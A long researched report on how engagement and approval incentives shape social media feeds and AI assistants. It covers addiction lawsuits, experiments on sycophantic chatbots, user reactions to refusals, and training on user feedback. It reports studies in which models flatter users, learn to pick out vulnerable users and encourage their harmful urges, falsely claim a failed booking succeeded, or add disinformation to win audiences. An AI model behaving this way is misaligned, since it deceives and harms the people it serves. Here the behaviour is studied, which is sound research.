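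A more targeted change did have an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of about 1,250 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing people more or less content hostile to the other party changed their feelings about that party by about two points on a hundred-point scale. The shift was small, and nobody knows how long it lasts. It is consistent with the earlier null results if the hostile material itself causes the effect, because a chronological feed removes only some of that material.

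### How much of the time do users regret?

Besides affecting political attitudes, a feed could harm people in a more ordinary way, by taking up their time. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, ran an experiment on roughly 2,000 American smartphone owners to estimate how much social media use comes from poor self-control. They tracked the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

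Some participants received an app that let them set daily limits on their phone use, starting the next day. Many set limits that restricted their use, which they would have had no reason to do if they always used their phones exactly as much as they wished. Having the option cut use by about 16% over twelve weeks. Other participants were paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their phone use during a three-week period. They reduced their use by well over a third, and some of the reduction lasted after the payments stopped, which is a sign of habit.

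The economists then fitted a model of habit and temptation to these responses and estimated that people would use the apps 31% less if they had no self-control problem. The exact number is uncertain, because it comes from a model and the participants were living through the first months of the pandemic. Even so, it implies that people would still choose to spend more than two-thirds of that time on the apps. If advertising revenue is proportional to time spent, a platform that cured its users' self-control problems would lose nearly a third of its income from them.

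### The trials over addictive design

American courts took up the question in 2026, mainly in cases about children. On March 24 a New Mexico jury found against Meta, and the next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), the Los Angeles jury held the companies responsible for designing their services to be addictive, and the judge let the verdict stand in June. That basis for liability mattered more than the award, which was only $6 million. Both companies appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported.

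The New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for hiding the extent of the harm to young users' mental health. In August a judge there added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*, and required changes over five years to protect teenagers.

A much larger case ended the same month. Twenty-nine states had taken Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, accusing it of deliberately building features that hook children. On August 26, in the trial's second week, Meta settled with them and with other states and territories. *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (Washington Examiner, 2026) put the minimum payment at $12.1 billion over ten years. *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* (Law360) reported that the judge approved the agreement that day. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*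 (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) gave Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, so even the maximum payment, spread over ten years, comes to less than 1% of that revenue a year.

The design changes may cost Meta more than the payments do. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes, which apply only to users under 18. These users get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from them, silence their notifications at night and during school hours, and offer them a feed without personalised ranking. An independent auditor will check compliance.

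One term recalls Ichihashi and Kim's finding that platforms can gain by limiting addictive features together. If the other major platforms accept similar rules, Meta's daily limit for teenagers drops to one hour, its overnight block gets longer, and it owes the further $5 billion that brings the total to $17.1 billion. Meta has urged its rivals to adopt similar measures. It may only want to look responsible, but if it expects to lose teenagers' time to less restricted apps, it has a good reason to want those apps restricted too.

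Snap, which makes Snapchat, settled with two teenagers on November 2, during the second Los Angeles trial. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled with them (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). A company that settles avoids a verdict, so these agreements provide little evidence about whether its product caused a particular illness. The juries ruled on liability for specific conduct and didn't estimate the average effect of an engagement-ranked feed. The cases do show that courts can make addictive design expensive, at least when the users are children. This correction came about twenty years after Facebook opened to the public in 2006.

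### What carries over to chat assistants

AI companies can run experiments as easily as Facebook could, and their tests can miss slow effects in the same way. Google's method for measuring what users learn would work for them too, if they were willing to wait. They could give one group of users a more flattering assistant for six months, then move everyone to the same version and see which group trusted it less.

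AI assistants also have free tiers, and ChatGPT's now includes advertising. Assistants may personalise more than feeds did, because they write a new answer for each person and can draw on what that person said last month. Twitter could only choose among tweets that other people had written.

But most people open a feed without a particular purpose, whereas they usually open an assistant to get something done. Many also pay for the assistant, directly or through an employer, while social networks had very little income of that kind. These differences matter least for users who come to an assistant just to talk.

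An assistant also has no crowd of creators competing for its ranking, as the Polish party did, so one of the slower harms of social media has no close equivalent inside the conversation. However, assistants are harder for researchers to study. Milli and colleagues could compare Twitter's ranking with a list of the newest tweets, which Twitter offered as an option. A chat assistant has no equivalent setting, so researchers who want to know whether commercial pressure has changed its answers must first decide what an answer without that pressure would look like.

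## Do users prefer models that are less honest or less safe?

An outsider can't see how a commercial assistant would answer without commercial pressure, but experimenters can build versions to compare. They usually do this by giving one model different system prompts, then assign people to the versions at random. One version might affirm whatever the user says, while another stays impartial or pushes back. If people prefer the less honest version, a company that follows their preferences will make its assistant less honest.

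### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorse what users have done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

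The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in one of the forum's disputes and read a reply that either backed them or told them they had been wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that responded in one of those two ways.

After the live conversations, people whose model had backed them rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people's belief that they were right rose by 43% to 62% and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21% to 28%. Among participants who also wrote to the other person in the dispute, three-quarters of those who had read a response disagreeing with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with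 half of those who had read one agreeing with them.

People still preferred the sycophantic model. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it 6% to 9% more. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions.

These experiments compared a model that approved of the user with one that disapproved. They had no neutral version because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral replies as approval. Unsurprisingly, people would rather hear they were right than wrong, and this alone doesn't show that they want flattery. But the sycophantic model in the live conversations endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, so the version people preferred resembles the products already on sale.

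In one experiment, half of the replies were warm and chatty and half were neutral and machine-like. In both styles, people gave higher ratings when the model agreed with them, so a friendly manner does not explain the preference for agreement either. Style made a clear difference only to trust in the model's integrity, which agreement raised less when the reply was warm.

### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

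Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral version in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The OpenAI model they used, GPT-4o, tended to affirm users even without instructions to do so, so they used a second pass to remove any validating language. Their five studies had 3,075 participants in total.

The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had no AI conversations. The rest had twelve conversations, on matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, with an assistant that affirmed them, stayed neutral or challenged them. People with the affirming assistant felt better after conversations, found them more helpful and were more eager to act on the advice. They also felt more understood, and that feeling grew over the three weeks even though the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations.

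The affirming assistant's drawbacks were small and easy to overlook. By the end of the study, people who used it rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The affirming group spent no less time with other people, and the two groups' emotional well-being didn't differ.

In a separate study, 500 people discussed a personal situation with all three assistants, without being told which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the affirming assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective.

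This is better evidence of a preference for sycophancy than the comparison with a disapproving model, because people could have chosen a neutral assistant and most did not. However, each conversation lasted only three exchanges and concerned a personal problem. In the three-week study, the researchers also deliberately chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, since uncritical agreement matters most there. The results are therefore weak evidence of what people want from an assistant when it is doing a task such as fixing a spreadsheet.

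Still, more than 45% of people chose one of the less agreeable assistants. A company could serve both groups by letting users pick a style, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that most people given a choice chose an agreeable assistant. This is a problem for the optional "coach" role that Anderson and colleagues proposed.

### Does more flattery win more approval?

A company can't tell from any of this whether to make its current assistant more flattering. It needs to compare the current version with a more sycophantic one.

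*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Naveed and Fain, compares four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. In the first test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the default version 60%, the mildly sycophantic version 45%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

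Then 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The accuracy-first assistant averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. But neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the default on satisfaction, trust or respect. Participants hadn't seen the versions give in to wrong answers in the earlier test, so they weren't knowingly choosing an unreliable assistant.

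Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted to use the same chatbot again, and carried out that choice for some of them. Typically, about 65% wanted the same chatbot. Extra flattery lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, while replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised it by 5.6 points. For these users, a company would have gained far more by improving the model than by changing how much it flattered them.

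The effect of agreement can also depend on how the assistant expresses it. Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2026), an experiment on trust in AI and attitudes to self-driving cars, found that agreement increased trust when it came without flattery, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that agreement raised an assistant's perceived integrity less when the tone was warm. People may take agreement as a considered opinion when the tone is neutral, but discount it when it sounds like praise.

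| Experiment | Versions compared | Which one users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving or disapproving | Approving |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming, neutral or challenging | Affirming, by a small majority |
| Naveed and Fain | Default or accuracy-first | Default |
| Naveed and Fain | Default or more sycophantic | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default or more sycophantic | Default, slightly |

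The experiments used different models and tasks, so their results can't be placed on a single scale. Still, they suggest that user approval rises as an assistant moves from critical to agreeable, then levels off at about the agreeableness of ordinary models. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that companies have already matched the level users like, and it means a company could lose some approval by making its assistant more candid.

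A company might be able to avoid that loss by teaching the model tact. Although the accuracy-first assistant was instructed to be respectful, it scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked its disagreement or the way it disagreed. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that a warmer tone wouldn't be enough, but an assistant can be tactful without sounding warm.

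More candour didn't always help users, either. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and the other about noisy neighbours. They then got feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant and revised their drafts. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default, but an automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails, perhaps because there wasn't much to criticise in the drafts.

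### What people say they want

When asked in general terms, people say they want honesty. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what kinds of support mattered to them when they needed advice. Participants cared much more about getting emotional support and recognition from someone close to them than from an AI, but they valued practical information roughly equally from either. Yet in the later study, most people chose the assistant that made them feel understood.

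One explanation is that people want the truth and think they are getting it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was repeating their own view. They were also more swayed by agreement when they thought the adviser was objective. Somebody who chooses a flattering assistant because it seems impartial is mistaken about the product, and might choose differently if they knew more.

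Another explanation is that people want different things at different moments. A person answering a survey is thinking about AI in general, whereas a person who has just described a painful argument may want sympathy more than accuracy. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues supports this explanation, since most people who picked the affirming assistant didn't say they chose it because its advice was better. Both explanations are probably true of some users. Better information would help the users described by the first explanation, but a person who knowingly prefers comfort would choose the affirming assistant anyway.

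People who say they distrust an AI's reply can still be swayed by it when it agrees with them. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but it affected their judgment of the dispute just as much.

### Do these preferences predict what people use or pay for?

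The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether users will keep using an assistant or pay for it, because most participants were paid to take part and none had to decide whether the assistant was worth $20 a month.

The experiments recorded little of people's behaviour, but what they did record gives no sign that candour drives people away. In the policy discussions, people liked the accuracy-first assistant less than the default but talked to it about as much, exchanging 3.57 messages with it on average and 3.38 with the default, a difference small enough to be chance. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people assigned to an AI assistant failed to finish all twelve sessions, and this share didn't differ significantly between the assistants. But participants received a $10 bonus for finishing, which would keep many people talking to an assistant they found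 annoying.

The choice to use a chatbot again in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is somewhat better evidence, because it could have real consequences. But participants were choosing a chatbot for only one more task in the same experiment, which is not much like choosing a subscription. Similarly, the 13% rise in intention to return that Cheng and colleagues found doesn't imply a 13% rise in retention.

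People also tend to use one assistant for many purposes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants were more likely to want an AI's help with complex tasks and tasks that had a right answer, and less likely to want it for moral decisions. Someone who subscribes because an assistant is good at analysing data may then ask it about a quarrel with their sister. They might enjoy its agreement, but that isn't why they subscribed, and they wouldn't necessarily cancel if it became more candid. This would weaken the link between sycophancy and revenue for a general-purpose assistant, but much less so for a product that people use mainly to talk about themselves.

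The protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o show that some users care a great deal about an assistant's manner, but they don't show how many. A long A/B test that tracked subscription renewals would show whether companies lose customers when their models are candid. Outside researchers generally can't run one, so the published evidence is stronger on what people like than on the behaviour that brings in money.

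### When an assistant admits that it can't answer

An honest assistant sometimes has to say that it doesn't know. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how people react to this and to a hallucination, a plausible but false answer. Each of their 599 participants saw responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some responses were correct, some were false, and in most groups of participants a few said only that the AI was unable to answer.

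Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. On a five-point scale, they rated correct answers about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and answers of either kind nearly two points higher than refusals on average. They noticed some difference in accuracy, rating false answers 0.82 points less accurate than correct ones.

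That doesn't mean they knowingly preferred falsehoods. The average accuracy rating was 3.5 and half the answers were false, so the false answers must have averaged about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. People seem to have regarded them as doubtful but possibly right, and a doubtful answer may well seem more useful than none.

Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. When the AI refused two of the 18 questions, an explanation, such as that it had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four, an explanation made no significant difference. More worryingly for an honest developer, people didn't rate the other answers of an AI that sometimes refused as more accurate than those of one that always answered, although a human expert who admits ignorance on one point may gain credibility on others.

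An assistant that guesses therefore has an advantage in satisfaction ratings. The experiment probably exaggerates that advantage, because all the questions had known answers that participants could reasonably expect the AI to find. Wrong answers also had no consequences for participants. Someone checking the dose of a medicine might be less satisfied with a confident guess, especially if they had been misled before.

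### How people judge refusals made on safety grounds

An assistant may also be able to answer but refuse because the request looks harmful. The largest body of evidence on how users judge these refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and vote for the better response. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to recognise different kinds of refusal and applied it to nearly 50,000 of these comparisons.

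| Type of response | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 16% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% |

An ethical refusal won only 4% of the time against an ordinary answer, and otherwise lost or tied. But a response that voiced ethical concerns and then helped anyway did as well as an ordinary answer. Voters evidently objected most to the lack of help, since they tolerated a warning when help came with it. The reason for refusing may also have mattered, as technical refusals won twice as often as ethical ones, though the two kinds responded to different prompts.

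Pasch also found that voters penalised ethical refusals less when the prompt was highly sensitive, for instance if it involved something illegal. Detailed refusals that engaged with the request did better than stock phrases. Many of the refused prompts contained nothing that an automated safety filter flagged, and these included dark humour, hypothetical scenarios and questions about cheating in video games. Voting against a refusal to help with a video game doesn't mean that the voter wants a dangerous model.

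Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tried to separate the effect of the user's motive from that of the response. They had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of queries and responses while playing a role. For example, a participant might play someone asking for classic jokes, either to compile a coffee-table book or to use against a particular group. The response could comply fully, refuse flatly, refuse with an explanation, decline and offer a related alternative, or give only general information, with nothing specific enough to act on ("partial compliance").

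Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their motive. Partial compliance came next of the five responses, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on measures such as satisfaction and willingness to use the model again. Participants playing a malicious role, who were correctly refused, reacted worse to refusals than those with an innocent purpose, who were wrongly refused. This fits poorly with Pasch's finding that voters were more forgiving when the prompt was clearly sensitive, but Pasch studied people's own requests, while these participants were acting out motives they had been given.

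Participants in the experiment compared a useful answer to a harmless-looking question with a less useful one. The researchers checked that no response, even a fully compliant one, contained harmful content, so participants never had to judge whether a model should provide something dangerous. The experiment therefore doesn't show that users want a model that helps them do harm.

The popularity of partial compliance also creates a conflict between safety and honesty. Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague or incomplete response that looks cooperative and contains no explicit refusal. A person with a legitimate need might not realise that the model had left something out, and so might not look elsewhere. Explaining a refusal or suggesting an alternative was less popular, but it lets the user know that the model has refused. A company that chose its style of refusal by user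 satisfaction alone could end up with the least transparent one.

### Do people leave after a refusal?

Votes and ratings show that refusals annoy people, but a company may care more about whether they leave. Comparing conversations with and without a refusal gives a misleading answer, because people who make risky requests often behave differently from everyone else. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gets round this with the fact that a model's responses are partly random. The same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another, so comparing what the two users do next gives an estimate of the refusal's effect:

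Effect = share who continued after a refusal − share who would have continued if the model had answered

Kireyev used public logs of 15 models to estimate how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation. He or she matched conversations in which a model refused with similar ones in which it answered, and adjusted statistically for the content and riskiness of the prompts. In one pair, two users gave the open model Vicuna the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. Vicuna refused one user, who left, but answered the other, who continued. Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

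The adjustment made a large difference for some models. Users of a model called Koala were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjustment reduced that gap to 3 points, which could have been due to chance. Most of the original gap came from the kind of prompt that led to a refusal. A company that looked only at the raw numbers would greatly overestimate how many users its safety rules were driving away.

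The effect was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17.4 points. It shrank to 13.4 for the version released that November and 9.8 for the one from January 2024. The way the model refused may have influenced the size of the effect. For the November version, the effect was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones, although the two may have been responses to different kinds of requests.

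Continuing to talk isn't always a good sign, either. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, users appeared more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Of the messages from those who continued, 78% repeated or escalated the request the model had just refused. An engagement measure would have counted these attempts to get around the model's safeguards as a success.

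Kireyev measured only whether people continued the same conversation, not whether they came back the next day or cancelled a subscription. The logs come from research-oriented sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and the models are no longer current. The effect of refusals also varied with the users: a refusal by GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic but by only 2.9 points in a sample selected for risky prompts.

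A rough calculation suggests that refusals cause few users of a general assistant to end a conversation. About 2.7% of the responses in Pasch's data were ethical refusals. If each refusal made a user ten percentage points less likely to continue, about 0.27 more conversations in every hundred would end. This estimate combines data from two different sets of users, so it gives only an order of magnitude. The effect could be many times larger for a role-play or companion app, where more of the requests may be sexual or violent. Kireyev says the companies behind such apps have the most reason to see refusals as a cause of lost users.

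### Disliking refusals and preferring a dangerous model

The evidence clearly shows that people dislike being refused, including in some cases where the refusal is justified. It doesn't show that they prefer a dangerous model, because none of these studies asked people to choose between an assistant that would help anybody make a weapon and one that wouldn't. Most users will never make such a request, so they lose nothing if the model refuses it, and they have good reason to want it to refuse other people. Chatbot Arena votes don't measure that interest, because only the person who made the request votes on the response.

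Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, come closest to estimating how refusals affect the choice between whole models. They used votes from the same website, by then called LMArena, to model people's choices between proprietary models and open ones, which anyone can download and run. The proprietary models refused more requests but still had larger estimated market shares, because their answers were better. Their stricter rules did reduce those shares somewhat, because lower-quality open models could compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same rules, the proprietary ones could gain a larger share.

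These market shares are estimates based on votes, not counts of paying customers. But they suggest that a company with a very good model can refuse dangerous requests and still compete, while a company with a weaker one may compete most easily by refusing less. So even if most users prefer the safer model overall, companies can still benefit from fulfilling the minority of requests that it refuses.

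Cutting needless refusals, by contrast, serves both the company and its users. Someone writing a crime novel gets the scene they asked for, and the company keeps a customer. But a vote against a refusal looks the same whether the model refused to write a dark joke or to help with fraud. A company that wants to stop the first kind of refusal and keep the second therefore needs information besides the vote.

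## What happens when models are trained on approval, use or sales?

When a company trains a model on users' reactions, the model's later responses reflect those users' preferences, including ones the company might not want to encourage. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how Meta used such reactions to retrain an assistant.

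### From a heart to a new model

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to attach a heart to it, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. Hearts are most common when people are bonding with the chatbot, getting recommendations or doing personal writing, and people often send one as they say goodbye. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-ups partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. That is only a correlation, since people who already like a chatbot are more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

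The researchers then trained a reward model on a million replies, most without hearts, to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. Across ten versions of the assistant, the correlation between this model's average score and the rate of hearts in live tests was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. Meta could therefore predict before a release whether users would send the new version more hearts or fewer.

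To update the chat model, the researchers had it write four answers to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest score. They used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and tried weights of zero, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. In an A/B test of the three resulting models, the one with a weight of 0.1 for hearts got 9.7% more hearts than the one with a weight of zero, and the one with a weight of 0.3 got 28% more.

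The models' replies also became more bubbly, and too much training for hearts produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety both fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The reward model for hearts also gave justified refusals lower scores, much as Chatbot Arena's voters do. But the helpfulness and safety scores came from other reward models, so they don't show whether anyone got worse advice.

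### Do raters reward flattery?

Researchers have long suspected that raters' comparisons teach models to flatter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. They had GPT-4 record how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then predicted the raters' choices:

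P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₂₃f₂₃))

Each f is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each a measures how much raters reward that feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

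Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

Optimizing for this reward model's scores had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Some kinds became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which trains the model to raise its score. But the model was already sycophantic when this training began, so raters' preferences were at most part of the cause.

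In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, narrow the claim further by asking whether the agreement was warranted. They used an AI grader to judge both the user's claims and the answers in three datasets. The first was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. The second was Chatbot Arena's votes. The third was Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries and was collected to study differences in values.

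| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Training can exaggerate even a small preference like 59%.

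Some of this preference is justified. When users made valid factual claims, people favored the more agreeable answer by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The results for mistaken claims about morals or relationships are more worrying but inconsistent. People favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters were judging replies to their own messages, which may explain why they rewarded unwarranted agreement most. If so, a company that replaces paid raters with its own users could end up rewarding more of it, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

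So the older claim that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them is too broad. The preference depends on what the user has said, who is judging and what they have been asked to judge. Even deserved agreement could cause trouble if it teaches a model that agreeing is usually rewarded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy the data would produce.

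The researchers trained models with AI judges instead of human raters. They started with a list of values such as supportiveness and user-centricity, picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had an AI model write a grading guide for each. The guide for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding awkward corrections even when the user was wrong. After 1,000 training steps, small models from Meta's open Llama family agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average if the judge rewarded these values, and in 36.9% if it rewarded their opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10.

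Randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions, so the wording of the guide matters. A company can make its model more sycophantic by asking a judge to favor qualities that sound wholesome. The effect was modest. By comparison, putting a description of the user before their question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 existing models, without any training.

### Rewarding longer conversations and return visits

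Chai, a companion app, was using its users' behaviour to choose replies well before Meta's experiment. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on signs that users had liked a reply, such as sending another message or not asking for a different reply. They left the chatbot unchanged, but it wrote four replies each time and the reward model picked the one to send.

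In the company's A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer. A separate 30-day test compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. A company that wants users to come back may therefore do better by avoiding replies they dislike than by prolonging each session, and this would probably be better for users too. But Chai's researchers treated engagement as the goal and didn't measure whether users benefited.

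In the later work at Meta, Han and colleagues went further by training the chat model itself for approval and measuring its helpfulness and safety as they did so.

### Manipulating the users who reward it

Training can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on conversations with simulated users, who were played by a second AI model. In each round, the second model rated the replies, and training then made the approved kinds of reply more likely.

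In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as returning to drugs. Most users approved of sound advice. A minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged their urges. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while still advising everyone else properly. Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the trained model and the original.

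In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because users gave bad ratings when it admitted the failure.

The researchers built these users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. It shows that a model can learn through training to pick out such people if they exist, and that a company looking at average behaviour could miss this. Han and colleagues trained on real users' hearts, and when they read through the replies, the most visible change was the cheerful tone. Reading a sample of replies would be a poor way to find a change that affects one user in fifty.

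### Moloch's Bargain

A company might train a model to win sales, votes or likes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated a market for each. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They told the models to stay faithful to the source.

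For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou tried two ways of training on the results. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages, which gives it some information about why a message won.

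After training, they used about a thousand new items in each market to compare each model with its original version. GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm. These are the results for text feedback, which won over the audience slightly better on average:

| Market and model | Contests won against the original | Harm checked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
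| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in campaign statements also rose by two to three percentage points, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose by less than half a point. One sales pitch described a watch case as having a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

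The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look more consistent than it was. They pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. The "increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of contests instead of half. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. A large relative increase can also be small in absolute terms, as when Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in a thousand to 13. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training.

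"Disinformation" also had a narrow meaning here. The grader looked for numbers that weren't in the source, so it would have missed false claims that contained no numbers.

The simulated audience is a further weakness. Its 20 members were mostly film characters. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, calls the use of so few AI personas a significant limitation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% in relative terms, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

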